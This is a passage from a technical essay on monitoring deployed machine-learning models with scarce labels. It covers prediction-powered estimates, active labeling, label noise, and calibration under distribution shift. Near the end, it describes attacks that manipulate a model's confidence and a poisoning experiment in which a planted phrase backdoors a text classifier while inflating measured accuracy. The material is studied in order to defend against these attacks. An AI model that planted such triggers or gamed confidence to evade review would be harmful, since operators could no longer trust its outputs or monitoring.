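Suppose a calibrated model gives 80% of its answers a confidence of 0.99 and the rest 0.54, for an accuracy of 90%. With 400 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, which would take 625 labels without the correction. If the model assigned the same confidence scores at random, the standard error would be 1.75 points, worse than the 1.5 points from the labels alone. The benefit depends on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An error that is the same for every answer does not affect the standard error, because subtracting a constant does not change the variance.

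*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the predictions by a weight λ, chosen from the data, to address the risk that the estimate is worse than one from the labels alone. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 removes the confidence scores from the estimate.

This method works only if the labeled cases are a random sample. In the earlier example, the fraud scores of flagged payments were 0.3 too high, while those of approved payments were correct. Average confidence was 99.75%, close to the true accuracy of 99.6%. If the bank calculated the correction from only its investigated alerts, it would subtract 0.3 from the confidence of every payment and estimate an accuracy of about 70%.

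*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the correction helps a monitor. The experiment gradually added noise to the images given to a classifier and supplied one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The classifier's average error rate since the start passed the tolerated level at step 600. A sequential test raised the alarm at about step 800 when it used only the true labels, and at about step 760 when it also used a second network's predicted labels for the unlabeled images. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

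The unlabeled images thus cut the delay by about a fifth. In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. Better guesses led to earlier alarms, which came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. Both figures include a tuned weight like the one in *PPI++*. The weight saved 19 steps with the smaller model and 11 with GPT-4.1.

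### Choosing which cases to label

An operator can learn more from the same labeling budget by labeling mainly the cases the model is unsure about, but a plain average over those cases would overstate the model's error because they are harder than usual. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Active Testing* that this bias is larger for overconfident models, and they remove it by weighting the labeled cases.

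Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine such weights with the correction for confidence. The operator gives each case *i* a probability π_i of being labeled, which is higher where the model is less certain. The estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( c_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(z_i - c_i) \right)$$

where ξ_i is 1 if the operator labels the case and 0 otherwise. A case with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times when it is selected. Since ξ_i equals π_i on average, the ratio ξ_i/π_i is 1 on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any choice of probabilities above zero.

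The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the error in the confidence score, which is √(*c*(1 − *c*)) for a calibrated model. Suppose the model with confidence scores of 0.99 and 0.54 gives 100,000 answers. With a budget of 400 labels, the operator would check about 178 of the 80,000 confident answers, each standing for 450 cases, and 222 of the 20,000 unsure ones, each standing for 90. The standard error falls to 0.9 points, and simple random sampling would need about 1,100 labels to match it. An unweighted average of the 400 labels would give an accuracy of about 74% instead of 90%.

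Now suppose fraudsters find a new trick, and the model gives the wrong answer to 1,000 of the 100,000 cases with a confidence of 0.9999. Each of these cases has only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being labeled. In about 80% of audits, the operator would label none of them and overestimate accuracy by about one percentage point. In most of the others, the operator would label one, which would count for 4,400 cases and lower the estimate by 4.4 points. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 for a random sample with the same correction.

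Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in real data. They used a poorly trained model to choose which people to survey about their approval of a presidential candidate's messaging, and the results were less precise than with random selection. Their remedy is to mix the two ways of sampling, in proportions that depend on how well the uncertainty estimates predict errors in an initial set of labels. In the fraud example, an equal mix would give every case at least half the chance of selection it would have in a random sample, and would reduce the standard error from 2.3 to about 1.2 points.

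They also tested the method on three collections of texts, where GPT-4o had stated its confidence in labels such as the political leaning of a news article. Choosing texts by that confidence alone often gave very imprecise estimates, while the mixture was almost never worse than random selection. The method still depends on a setting for how far to distrust the error estimates, and a poor setting can make the sampling too close to random selection or too far from it.

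As another safeguard, Kossen and colleagues suggest choosing cases with a second model that can disagree with the first. Random forests, for example, helped them evaluate neural networks. They advise against relying on the monitored model's own uncertainty unless computing power is scarce and there is reason to trust that uncertainty. A second model trained on the same past frauds could still miss a new kind of fraud, so some random sampling remains useful.

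### Buying labels when the estimate becomes uncertain

An operator could pay for labels only when the label-free estimate becomes doubtful, rather than every month. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that takes this approach to gradual drift. It matches each new case to similar cases in the previous batch, which it has already matched to the batch before, and so on back to the original labeled data. It then estimates the new case's correct answer from the labels at the end of these chains.

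If the chains lead to conflicting labels, the estimate is uncertain. The monitor calculates the standard deviation of each case's estimated correctness and averages it over the batch. If 90% of an answer's matched labels are "right" and 10% are "wrong", the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. When the average exceeds 0.1, the operator labels the most uncertain cases. The average would exceed 0.1, for instance, if more than a third of the cases had a 9-to-1 split and the rest had no conflict.

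Koebler and colleagues tested the monitor on three artificial datasets that shifted slightly at each of 100 steps. At each intervention, the operator labeled half of the current batch. The operator needed 10 to 15 interventions when choosing the most uncertain cases, and 19 to 35 when choosing at random or by a rule based on expected loss. If all batches were the same size, choosing the most uncertain cases meant labeling 5% to 7.5% of all cases.

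Part of this advantage follows from the design, because the monitor intervenes when uncertainty is high and the winning rule picks the labels that reduce uncertainty most. On one dataset, random selection gave slightly more accurate final estimates for two of the three classifiers, with errors of about 2 points, but it used more than twice as many labels.

A more realistic test used American school yearbook portraits. The researchers trained a model to classify gender using portraits from 1930 to 1934, then measured its accuracy on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy was almost constant until 1966, fell sharply and then partly recovered by 1996. One likely reason for the fall is that men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's hairstyles around 1930. Of the label-free methods tested, only the matching method tracked the fall, and with the extra labels it also tracked the recovery.

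The method relies on similar cases in successive batches having similar labels. If fraudsters start imitating grocery purchases, the monitor will match their payments to old, genuine ones. The matched labels will all agree, so uncertainty will stay low and the operator will not request any new labels. The method also selects cases without randomness or weighting, so the remaining errors may not average out. An operator could guard against this by labeling a small random sample from every batch and adding targeted labels only when uncertainty rises.

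### Late, costly and wrong labels

Critics point out that true labels arrive too late for a monitor to act on. Supporters reply that paying for a label can shorten the wait. An analyst can phone a customer today instead of waiting for a chargeback, and a second radiologist can read an X-ray the same afternoon. Paying doesn't shorten the wait for loans, because nobody can find out today whether a borrower will default next year.

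When the operator can't get outcomes sooner, it can extrapolate from the labels that have arrived. If 40% of chargebacks usually arrive within two weeks and the bank has received 20 by then, it can expect 50 in total. Solozobov warns that this works only if the reporting pattern stays the same and the early labels resemble the later ones. If customers become slower and only 25% of chargebacks arrive within two weeks, the bank will receive 12 or 13 of the 50 and estimate a total of only about 31.

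Solozobov also estimates how quickly old labels lose their value, scoring the quality of the available evidence from 0 to 1. Even without drift, the score falls below its minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. That figure depends heavily on an assumed rate of decay, so a bank should not adopt it as a deadline. More generally, Solozobov recommends checking true labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the operator can tolerate.

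Labeling time limits how often an operator can check. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each payment, 400 labels take about 67 hours. Spread over a month, that is about 13 labels a day, which gives each day's estimate a standard error of 8 points. A sudden fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would typically take about three days to detect. Targeted sampling reduces the work, and supporters of label checks can also accept simple input checks for sudden faults such as the cents-for-euros bug. They would still want labels for the changes that input checks miss.

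Wrong labels are a problem that a larger sample cannot solve. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of cases in a yes/no task, regardless of whether the model is right. A model with 90% accuracy then appears to have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. The 4-point error is larger than the fall that 400 labels are meant to detect. If the reviewers' error rate *e* is constant, the operator can recover the true accuracy from the measured accuracy *M*:

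$$A = \frac{M - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Here this gives (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.90. To estimate *e*, two reviewers can label some of the same cases independently. If each mislabels 5% of cases, they should disagree on about 9.5%. But counting disagreements misses the mistakes they share, such as when a convincing fraud fools them both. Reviewers should also not see the model's answer first. If they tend to accept it when unsure, the model will appear more accurate than it is.

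The hardest labels to get are those that the model's own decisions prevent or alter. A bank can let a random 2% of flagged payments through and see which are fraudulent. If the model flags 500 payments a day, the bank would release ten, about three of them fraudulent. After 30 days, it would have 300 outcomes and could estimate precision with a standard error of 2.6 points, but it would have let through about 90 frauds. Releasing only small payments would cost less, but the bank would learn little about the large ones.

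A hospital cannot ignore a random sample of warnings to find out which patients would get worse without treatment. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients who trigger a warning would get worse without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show only 30 patients getting worse, so the model's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%. If treatment improves, the apparent precision falls further, although the warnings are as good as before. Doctors can review a random sample of patient records and judge whether each warning was justified when it appeared, but their labels are then expert opinions about what would have happened without treatment.

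## Does confidence still follow errors when conditions change?

Because labels are late, costly or distorted, a monitor has to rely on inputs and confidence at least part of the time. Whether that works depends on what has changed. If only the mix of inputs is different, confidence may still follow errors, though it sometimes has to be corrected first. If the correct answers have changed but the inputs have not, no calculation on the inputs and the model's outputs can detect the change.

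### Two worlds with the same data

To prove that a monitor without fresh labels always needs an assumption, Deng compares two situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. Suppose a fraud classifier receives 1,000 payments in a day. It gives 900 small grocery purchases a fraud score of 0.02 and approves them, and gives 100 electronics purchases a score of 0.9 and flags them.

In the unchanged world, the scores are right. Eighteen of the grocery purchases and 90 of the electronics purchases are fraudulent, so accuracy is 97.2%, the same as average confidence. In the changed world, fraudsters have learned to make purchases that look exactly like ordinary groceries. Now 180 of the 900 grocery purchases are fraudulent, so accuracy is 81%.

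Every label-free indicator has the same value in both worlds. The population stability index, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the domain classifier use only the inputs, which are identical. The scores depend only on the inputs and the model, so average confidence stays at 97.2%, and so does any accuracy estimate based on it. Perturbed trials run the same model on the same altered inputs, so their results are also the same. A second model would give the same answers in both worlds too. Old labels do not help because the two worlds share the same past.

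A monitor's chance of raising an alarm is therefore the same in both:

$$P_{\text{changed}}(\text{alarm}) = P_{\text{unchanged}}(\text{alarm})$$

If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of days in the unchanged world, it has a 1% chance of detecting the new fraud on any given day. The same reasoning limits how good an accuracy estimate *Â* can be:

$$|\hat{A} - A_{\text{unchanged}}| + |\hat{A} - A_{\text{changed}}| \ge |A_{\text{unchanged}} - A_{\text{changed}}|$$

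The two accuracies differ by 16.2 points, so any estimate must be at least 8.1 points off in one of the worlds.

The argument holds only if the inputs match exactly, and real fraudsters' purchases may not. Fraudsters might shop at unusual hours or use newly registered phones. If more inputs are recorded, fewer worlds look the same, at least until the fraudsters adapt. True labels separate the two worlds much more directly. An analyst who checks 100 random grocery purchases should find about two frauds in the unchanged world and about 20 in the changed one.

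Labels collected before release cannot always show how a model will behave afterward. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this using two models and an input that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores the input and the other gives it a large weight, but they make identical predictions in testing, with the same accuracy and calibration, however many labels the tester has. In a simulation, both had a test accuracy of 82%, but the second model's accuracy dropped to 41% when the input was no longer zero after release. Inspecting the model's weights would have exposed the difference.

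### Calibration when the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift rules out the changed world by definition, because each kind of payment stays as likely to be fraudulent as before. Calibration can still fail, and Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition under which it survives. Let η(*x*) be the true probability of fraud for input *x*, and let *S* be the model's score. The scores are as well calibrated after the shift as before if, for every score *s*,

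$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\eta(X) \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\eta(X) \mid S = s]$$

For the scores to stay calibrated, the payments that receive a given score must have the same average risk as before. Suppose half the payments with a score of 0.8 are hotel bookings with a true risk of 0.9, and half are electronics purchases with a true risk of 0.7. The average risk is 0.8, so the score is calibrated. If hotel bookings make up three quarters of this group in July, the average risk rises to 0.85 and the score is too low. If the classifier had given the hotel bookings 0.9 and the electronics purchases 0.7, a change in their proportions would not have affected calibration.

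Confidence follows errors best under covariate shift when the model gives different scores to cases with different risks. The logistic regression that Kivimäki and colleagues tested on circular boundaries did the opposite, giving nearly every case the same confidence.

Real models often fail to meet this condition. According to the summary in Dogah's *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under dataset shift even where accuracy partly holds up. Their shifts were artificial, but Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, found the same problem in 36 months of real data from an industrial test rig, where the task was to identify which of six gases was present from the readings of 16 sensors.

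Jourdan and colleagues trained several kinds of model on half of the first ten months' data. All were well calibrated on the other half but much worse calibrated over the next 26 months, as the sensors aged and conditions changed. Calibration worsened least for random forests, which average many decision trees. Calibration also varied more between repeated training runs after the drift than before it. They conclude that good calibration on the original data usually cannot predict calibration on drifted data.

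Newer image models are better calibrated when conditions change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. Some models started from random weights, and others started from foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad collections of data. The models built on foundation models were consistently better calibrated, both on the original kind of data and after the shift.

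Ensembles also helped on both kinds of data, and ensembles of models built on foundation models gave the best results. Calibrating each member before combining them worked better than calibrating the finished ensemble. Methods designed specifically for calibration under shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones.

Calibration can worsen during training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration while they trained two image classifiers and fine-tuned a language model, Llama3-8B. In all three, the expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one image classifier, ECE was lowest at about epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). These tests used data without any shift, but they still matter for monitoring because a bank that retrains its classifier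 for longer may see average confidence rise with almost no gain in accuracy.

### Recalibrating for new conditions

If the risk for each kind of input has not changed, an operator can recalibrate without new labels by reweighting old labeled cases to match the new mix of inputs, as PAPE does. Dong and colleagues warn that these weights make the result unstable when some inputs have become much more common.

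Suppose the bank has 5,000 labeled payments, only five of them from online pharmacies, and pharmacies now account for 20% of payments. Each of the five gets a weight of 200, and together they determine a fifth of the result. If one of them happens to be fraudulent, it alone adds 4 percentage points to the estimated fraud rate. A common measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

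$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is about 123, so the 5,000 labels are worth no more than 123 unweighted ones.

Dong and colleagues avoid the weights by changing how the model trains. They add a second output to the network that estimates the true probability η(*x*), and penalize the model when payments with the same score have different average estimates in the old and new data. This requires new data, but the data can be unlabeled. However, the second output also learns from the old labels, so its estimates for unfamiliar inputs may be poor for the same reason as the model's.

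Roschewitz and colleagues found a remedy for single models that requires no data from the new conditions. They added a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the labeled data used for calibration. This probably works because calibrating on images that belong to none of the classes lowers the model's confidence. The remedy often made calibration worse on unshifted data, and for ensembles it worsened the trade-off between calibration on shifted and unshifted data. If the error on unshifted data is constant, a monitor could subtract it, as the simple form of DoC does.

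Recalibration also assumes that labels keep the same meaning. Dogah fitted temperatures to single labels and to the spread of many people's judgments of the same example. For small language models, the temperatures fitted to the spread were 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, which means much lower confidence. Part of the difference is probably due to the examples with many judgments being unusually ambiguous. But a bank could have a similar problem if it calibrated its scores on confirmed chargebacks and later evaluated them against analysts' suspicions.

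None of these methods helps in the world with the new grocery fraud. Its inputs match the old ones, so every weight is 1 and recalibration leaves the scores unchanged.

### Confidence and errors over months and years

The same study by Shakhovska and colleagues followed two text classifiers as their data aged. It introduces the competence envelope, the range of conditions in which both a model's predictions and their explanations stay within set limits. A label-free monitor is supposed to detect when the model leaves that range.

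One classifier learned from 4,000 messages that Russian-language war-reporting channels posted on Telegram in January 2026. It predicted whether a message would be in the most-forwarded or least-forwarded third. The other learned from 4,000 Reddit posts about the climate from 2019 and predicted whether a post would get many upvotes or few. For each later period, the table shows the average uncertainty (one minus average confidence) and the share of answers that were wrong.

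| Telegram, 2026 | Mean uncertainty | True error | Reddit | Mean uncertainty | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

For a calibrated model, the uncertainty and error columns would match. On Telegram, uncertainty rose by 3 points between January and May, while the error rose by 21. From March to May, uncertainty fell slightly, from 0.247 to 0.242, although the error rose from 0.275 to 0.346. An operator who watched only average confidence would have concluded that the model had stopped getting worse in March.

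The rise from January to February may be partly an artifact. Each message also had a set of possible answers, designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. On fresh January messages, about 90% of these sets should include the correct answer, however much data the model learned from. Instead, the share rose from 90.6% with 300 training messages to 95.3% with 4,000, and the Reddit results for 2019 show the same pattern. A likely explanation is that some of the test messages were also in the training data, which would make January's error look too low. Later months would not be affected.

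Shakhovska and colleagues report rank correlations between monitor and error of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, where 1 would mean the two always rise and fall together. They attribute these correlations to a monitor that combines uncertainty with two other signals, but in their supplementary table they list the same correlations for mean uncertainty alone. With only five periods, a random ordering would reach 0.60 about 18% of the time and 0.90 about 4% of the time. Without January, the Telegram correlation drops to about 0.2. The error rose in every period on both sites, so counting the months since training would have given a perfect correlation.

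They also write that the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead. But each reading comes from the same period as the error it is compared with, so at best the monitor detects errors as they happen.

The monitor was more useful for ranking messages by risk. When the Telegram classifier answered only the 70% of messages that the monitor rated least risky, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. On Reddit, the error rate fell from 32% to 27%. A signal can identify some of the riskier cases even when its average no longer reflects the model's error rate.

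In another experiment, they simulated a sudden fault by distorting the text data in a system for classifying Reddit posts. The system combined two classifiers, one that used the text and one that used data about the author and the community. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities gave an error of 45%. Weighting each classifier by its confidence gave exactly the same error, as it always will with two classifiers and a yes/no question, because the more confident classifier determines the decision under both methods. The researchers instead conclude that the distortion made confidence weighting fail.

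The experiment still gives evidence against trusting confidence. The intact classifier alone had an error of 29%, but the plain average of the two had an error of 45%. If the broken classifier had become unsure, the average would have mostly matched the intact one's predictions and done about as well. The broken classifier must therefore often have been wrong and more confident than the intact one.

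### Detecting change with a badly calibrated signal

The Telegram results suggest that a monitor needs well-calibrated confidence to notice a decline, but an earlier comparison found otherwise. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) built on a method Baier and colleagues proposed in 2021 that uses a neural network's uncertainty in place of its unknown error rate.

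Baier and colleagues ran the network several times on each input, with a different random part of it switched off each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Winter and colleagues turned the averaged probabilities *p_k* of the *K* classes into an uncertainty by calculating their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. A change detector called ADWIN then looks for shifts in the entropy. It keeps a window of recent values and, after each new one, checks whether it can split the window into an older and a newer part whose averages clearly differ. If so, it signals drift and discards the older part.

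Winter and colleagues compared five sources of uncertainty on seven data streams. They trained each network on the first 5% of a stream and retrained it whenever ADWIN signaled drift. SWAG, which averages over many slightly different versions of the network's weights, was clearly the best calibrated on six of the streams. The table compares it with an ordinary network that ran once per input. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

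| Data stream | Ordinary network, without → with retraining | SWAG, without → with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.273 → 0.455 | 0.299 → 0.460 |
| Electricity prices | 0.178 → 0.424 | 0.191 → 0.419 |
| Time-lapse images | 0.532 → 0.537 | 0.520 → 0.540 |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 0.471 → 0.519 | 0.480 → 0.514 |
| Insects, incremental drift | 0.087 → 0.241 | 0.100 → 0.301 |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 0.304 → 0.530 | 0.299 → 0.445 |
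| Insects, incremental and recurring | 0.141 → 0.253 | 0.160 → 0.302 |

With retraining, the five methods' average scores over the seven streams ranged only from 0.417 to 0.426. Better calibration brought almost no benefit, and the ordinary network took the least computing time.

The experiment is a weak test of drift detection, however, because it measures predictions after retraining and not whether ADWIN found the drift. A network may improve just because it retrains often. To check this, Winter and colleagues retrained SWAG equally often at evenly spaced times. Compared with this schedule, retraining when ADWIN signaled drift was clearly better on three streams, made little difference on two and was clearly worse on the other two. They also used four sensitivity settings across the seven streams, ranging from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰, and an operator with a new stream may not know which to choose.

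The general finding is still plausible, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let the gap *g* be average confidence minus accuracy. The change in average confidence between two periods is then

$$\Delta \bar{c} = \Delta A + \Delta g$$

If the gap between average confidence and accuracy stays the same, both change by the same amount, however large the gap is. A model with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy is badly calibrated, but if both fall by 10 points, a change detector will respond just as it would for a calibrated model with the same drop. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy before the drift, while detection depends on how the overall gap changes during it.

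On Telegram, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 2.8 to 10.4 points between March and May, as accuracy fell by 7.1 points and confidence rose by 0.5. The classifier was fairly well calibrated on average in March, but its confidence did not reflect the later decline in accuracy.

Average confidence, like average predicted risk, can stay the same when opposite changes in different kinds of payment cancel out. If a model gives every answer a confidence of practically 100%, a detector has no variation in confidence to measure. If the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change, confidence doesn't change either, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by exactly as much as accuracy falls.

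Even when a detector finds a change, its output doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen or by how much. Estimating the drop requires knowing the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which requires either calibration or labels.

### When somebody alters confidence on purpose

An attacker can also change conditions deliberately, by altering an input slightly so that the model's confidence changes but its answer does not. In a yes/no task, confidence can range from 0.51 to 0.99 without changing the answer. Lowering confidence on many payments could trigger false alarms and overload the analysts. Raising it on payments the model gets wrong could keep them from being reviewed. Accuracy stays the same, so even with true labels for every payment, the bank would not detect the attack unless it also checked calibration.

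Some methods guarantee a limit to such changes. The standard one is randomized smoothing, a form of the majority vote described earlier in which the copies are perturbed with random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that a small enough change to the input cannot alter the result of the vote, because the altered input produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies.

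*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the guarantee to confidence. A unanimous vote does not mean that the model is sure, because every noisy copy could favor the same answer with a confidence of only 0.51. The method therefore averages the confidence over the copies and limits how far a perturbation can move that average. If the average is *p*, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the perturbation is no larger than *R*, a standard bound on the altered average *p′* is

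$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and *R* = 0.25, the confidence must stay between 0.78 and 0.96. The answer cannot change until the perturbation reaches 0.64, where the lower limit falls to 0.5.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) combines the two guarantees to limit the damage to calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Within the limits above, an attacker who knows the correct answers could lower confidence to 0.78 on every right answer and raise it to 0.96 on every wrong one. Average confidence would fall only to 0.80, but the ECE would rise to 0.29. The wrong answers would have the highest confidence, so a bank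 that sent the least confident cases to its analysts would miss every error.

The guarantees cover only very small perturbations. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, a perturbation of size 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, it would brighten every value by less than one level. The new camera setting in the inspection example would change an image far more than that. Smoothing is also slow, because each answer requires many runs of the model. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this its main weakness and proposes adjusting the number of runs for each input.

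Smoothing also does not protect against an attacker who changes the training data. Shakhovska and colleagues simulated this by planting a rare phrase in some of the heavily forwarded Telegram messages, so that the classifier learned to associate the phrase with popularity. At the strongest setting, the classifier called 88% of unpopular messages popular when the phrase was added, compared with 28% without planted training messages. Measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89% because the validation messages also contained the phrase. The only indicator that tracked the attack was a measure of how far the model's weights had moved from their original pattern, which rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the researchers' alarm limit of 0.20.

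## Can a monitor tell faulty data from a wrong model?

When an indicator moves, the operator has to decide what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* illustrates the difficulty with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel, partly from how much they have been listening. One week, recorded listening drops. Subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the join that matches subscribers to their listening records may have failed, and the software may have entered zero for everyone it could not match. Those subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before, but the recorded data can look the same in both cases.

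### Four causes and their repairs

A change in the model's average confidence that week could have several causes. One is the failed join, a recording fault that an engineer has to repair. Another is a valid new population, such as students who sign up for a discount and listen only at weekends. The model may handle them well and need no repair, or it may need recalibration.

Concept drift would mean that listening habits no longer predict cancellation as they used to, perhaps because a rival service has launched and even heavy listeners are leaving. The model's confidence does not respond to that change itself, but it will shift if subscribers also listen less while they try the rival. Concept drift calls for new labels and retraining. Finally, the model may be fragile, meaning that its scores jump after a change that should not matter, such as the padding fault described earlier. Restoring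 the old setting or training a more robust model would fix this.

Retraining the model is the wrong repair while the join is broken. The model will learn that zero listening is only a weak sign of cancellation, and its predictions will be wrong again once somebody repairs the join.

Comparing predictions with true labels reveals errors but not always their cause. Suppose 1,000 subscribers have stopped listening, and 40% of them cancel. The failed join then records zero listening for another 1,000 subscribers who listen every day, of whom 5% cancel. The cancellation rate among subscribers with a recorded zero falls from 40% to 22.5%. This looks like concept drift because the relation between recorded input and outcome has changed, although subscribers are behaving as before.

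### A fault that raises confidence

A recording fault can also hide behind an indicator that appears to improve. Suppose a clinic uses a logistic model to estimate the probability *p* that a patient has an infection from the patient's temperature *T* in degrees Celsius:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.5\,(T-38)$$

At 37 °C the log-odds of infection are −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38, so the model predicts "no infection" with a confidence of 0.62. If the feed switches to Fahrenheit, the same patient's temperature arrives as 98.6. The log-odds rise to 30.3, and the model predicts "infection" with a probability within a trillionth of 1.

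Suppose the model was calibrated before the switch, and 80 of every 100 patients have a temperature of 37 °C and the other 20 have 39.5 °C. Its average confidence and accuracy are then both 63%. After the switch, the model calls every patient infected, so its accuracy falls to 44%, the share of patients who are infected. Its average confidence rises to practically 100%, so any accuracy estimate based on confidence would rise too.

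The model would also seem more stable than before in perturbed trials, because shifting 98.6 by half a degree either way changes no answer and has almost no effect on the probability. A different recording fault would lower confidence. If the feed failed and the software filled in 38 for every patient, every probability would be 0.5. Whether confidence rises or falls therefore does not identify the cause.

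### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Many researchers divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data that no model could remove, as when a blurred scan fits two diagnoses equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more training data could reduce. An operator who could measure the two separately might suspect the data when aleatoric uncertainty rises and the model when epistemic uncertainty rises.

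The usual way to separate them uses an ensemble of *M* models. If *p_m* is the probability distribution that member *m* assigns to the possible answers and *H* is the entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the noise term is the members' average entropy. The remainder, the mutual information *I*, measures how much the members disagree.

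Suppose one ensemble member gives a payment a 0.9 probability of fraud and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. If both members give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is noise. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating the two parts separately, relies on the same contrast between members whose predictions are all uncertain and members whose predictions are confident but conflicting.

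This would not help with the Fahrenheit fault. If two members of an ensemble had slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5, their log-odds at 98.6 would be about 24 and 36. Both members would give an infection a probability of almost 1, so noise and disagreement would both be practically zero.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the interpretation of the two parts also depends on what one counts as the model. If the operator is unsure which of the two fraud models to use, their disagreement is uncertainty about the model. But if the operator always uses their average, the ensemble is a single model that gives a probability of 0.5, and the whole bit of uncertainty counts as noise.

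### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that estimates of data noise and model uncertainty influenced each other, although changing the model should not affect the noise in the data. Ensembles separated the two estimates best.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied the entropy formula to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The formula's estimates of noise and disagreement rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. If the formula worked, an image could score high on one and low on the other. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

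Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models have fewer similar images to learn from. For a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45. They separated the two estimates better by taking them from different methods. An ordinary network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. But they had tuned and tested the distance method on the same kind and strength of image corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

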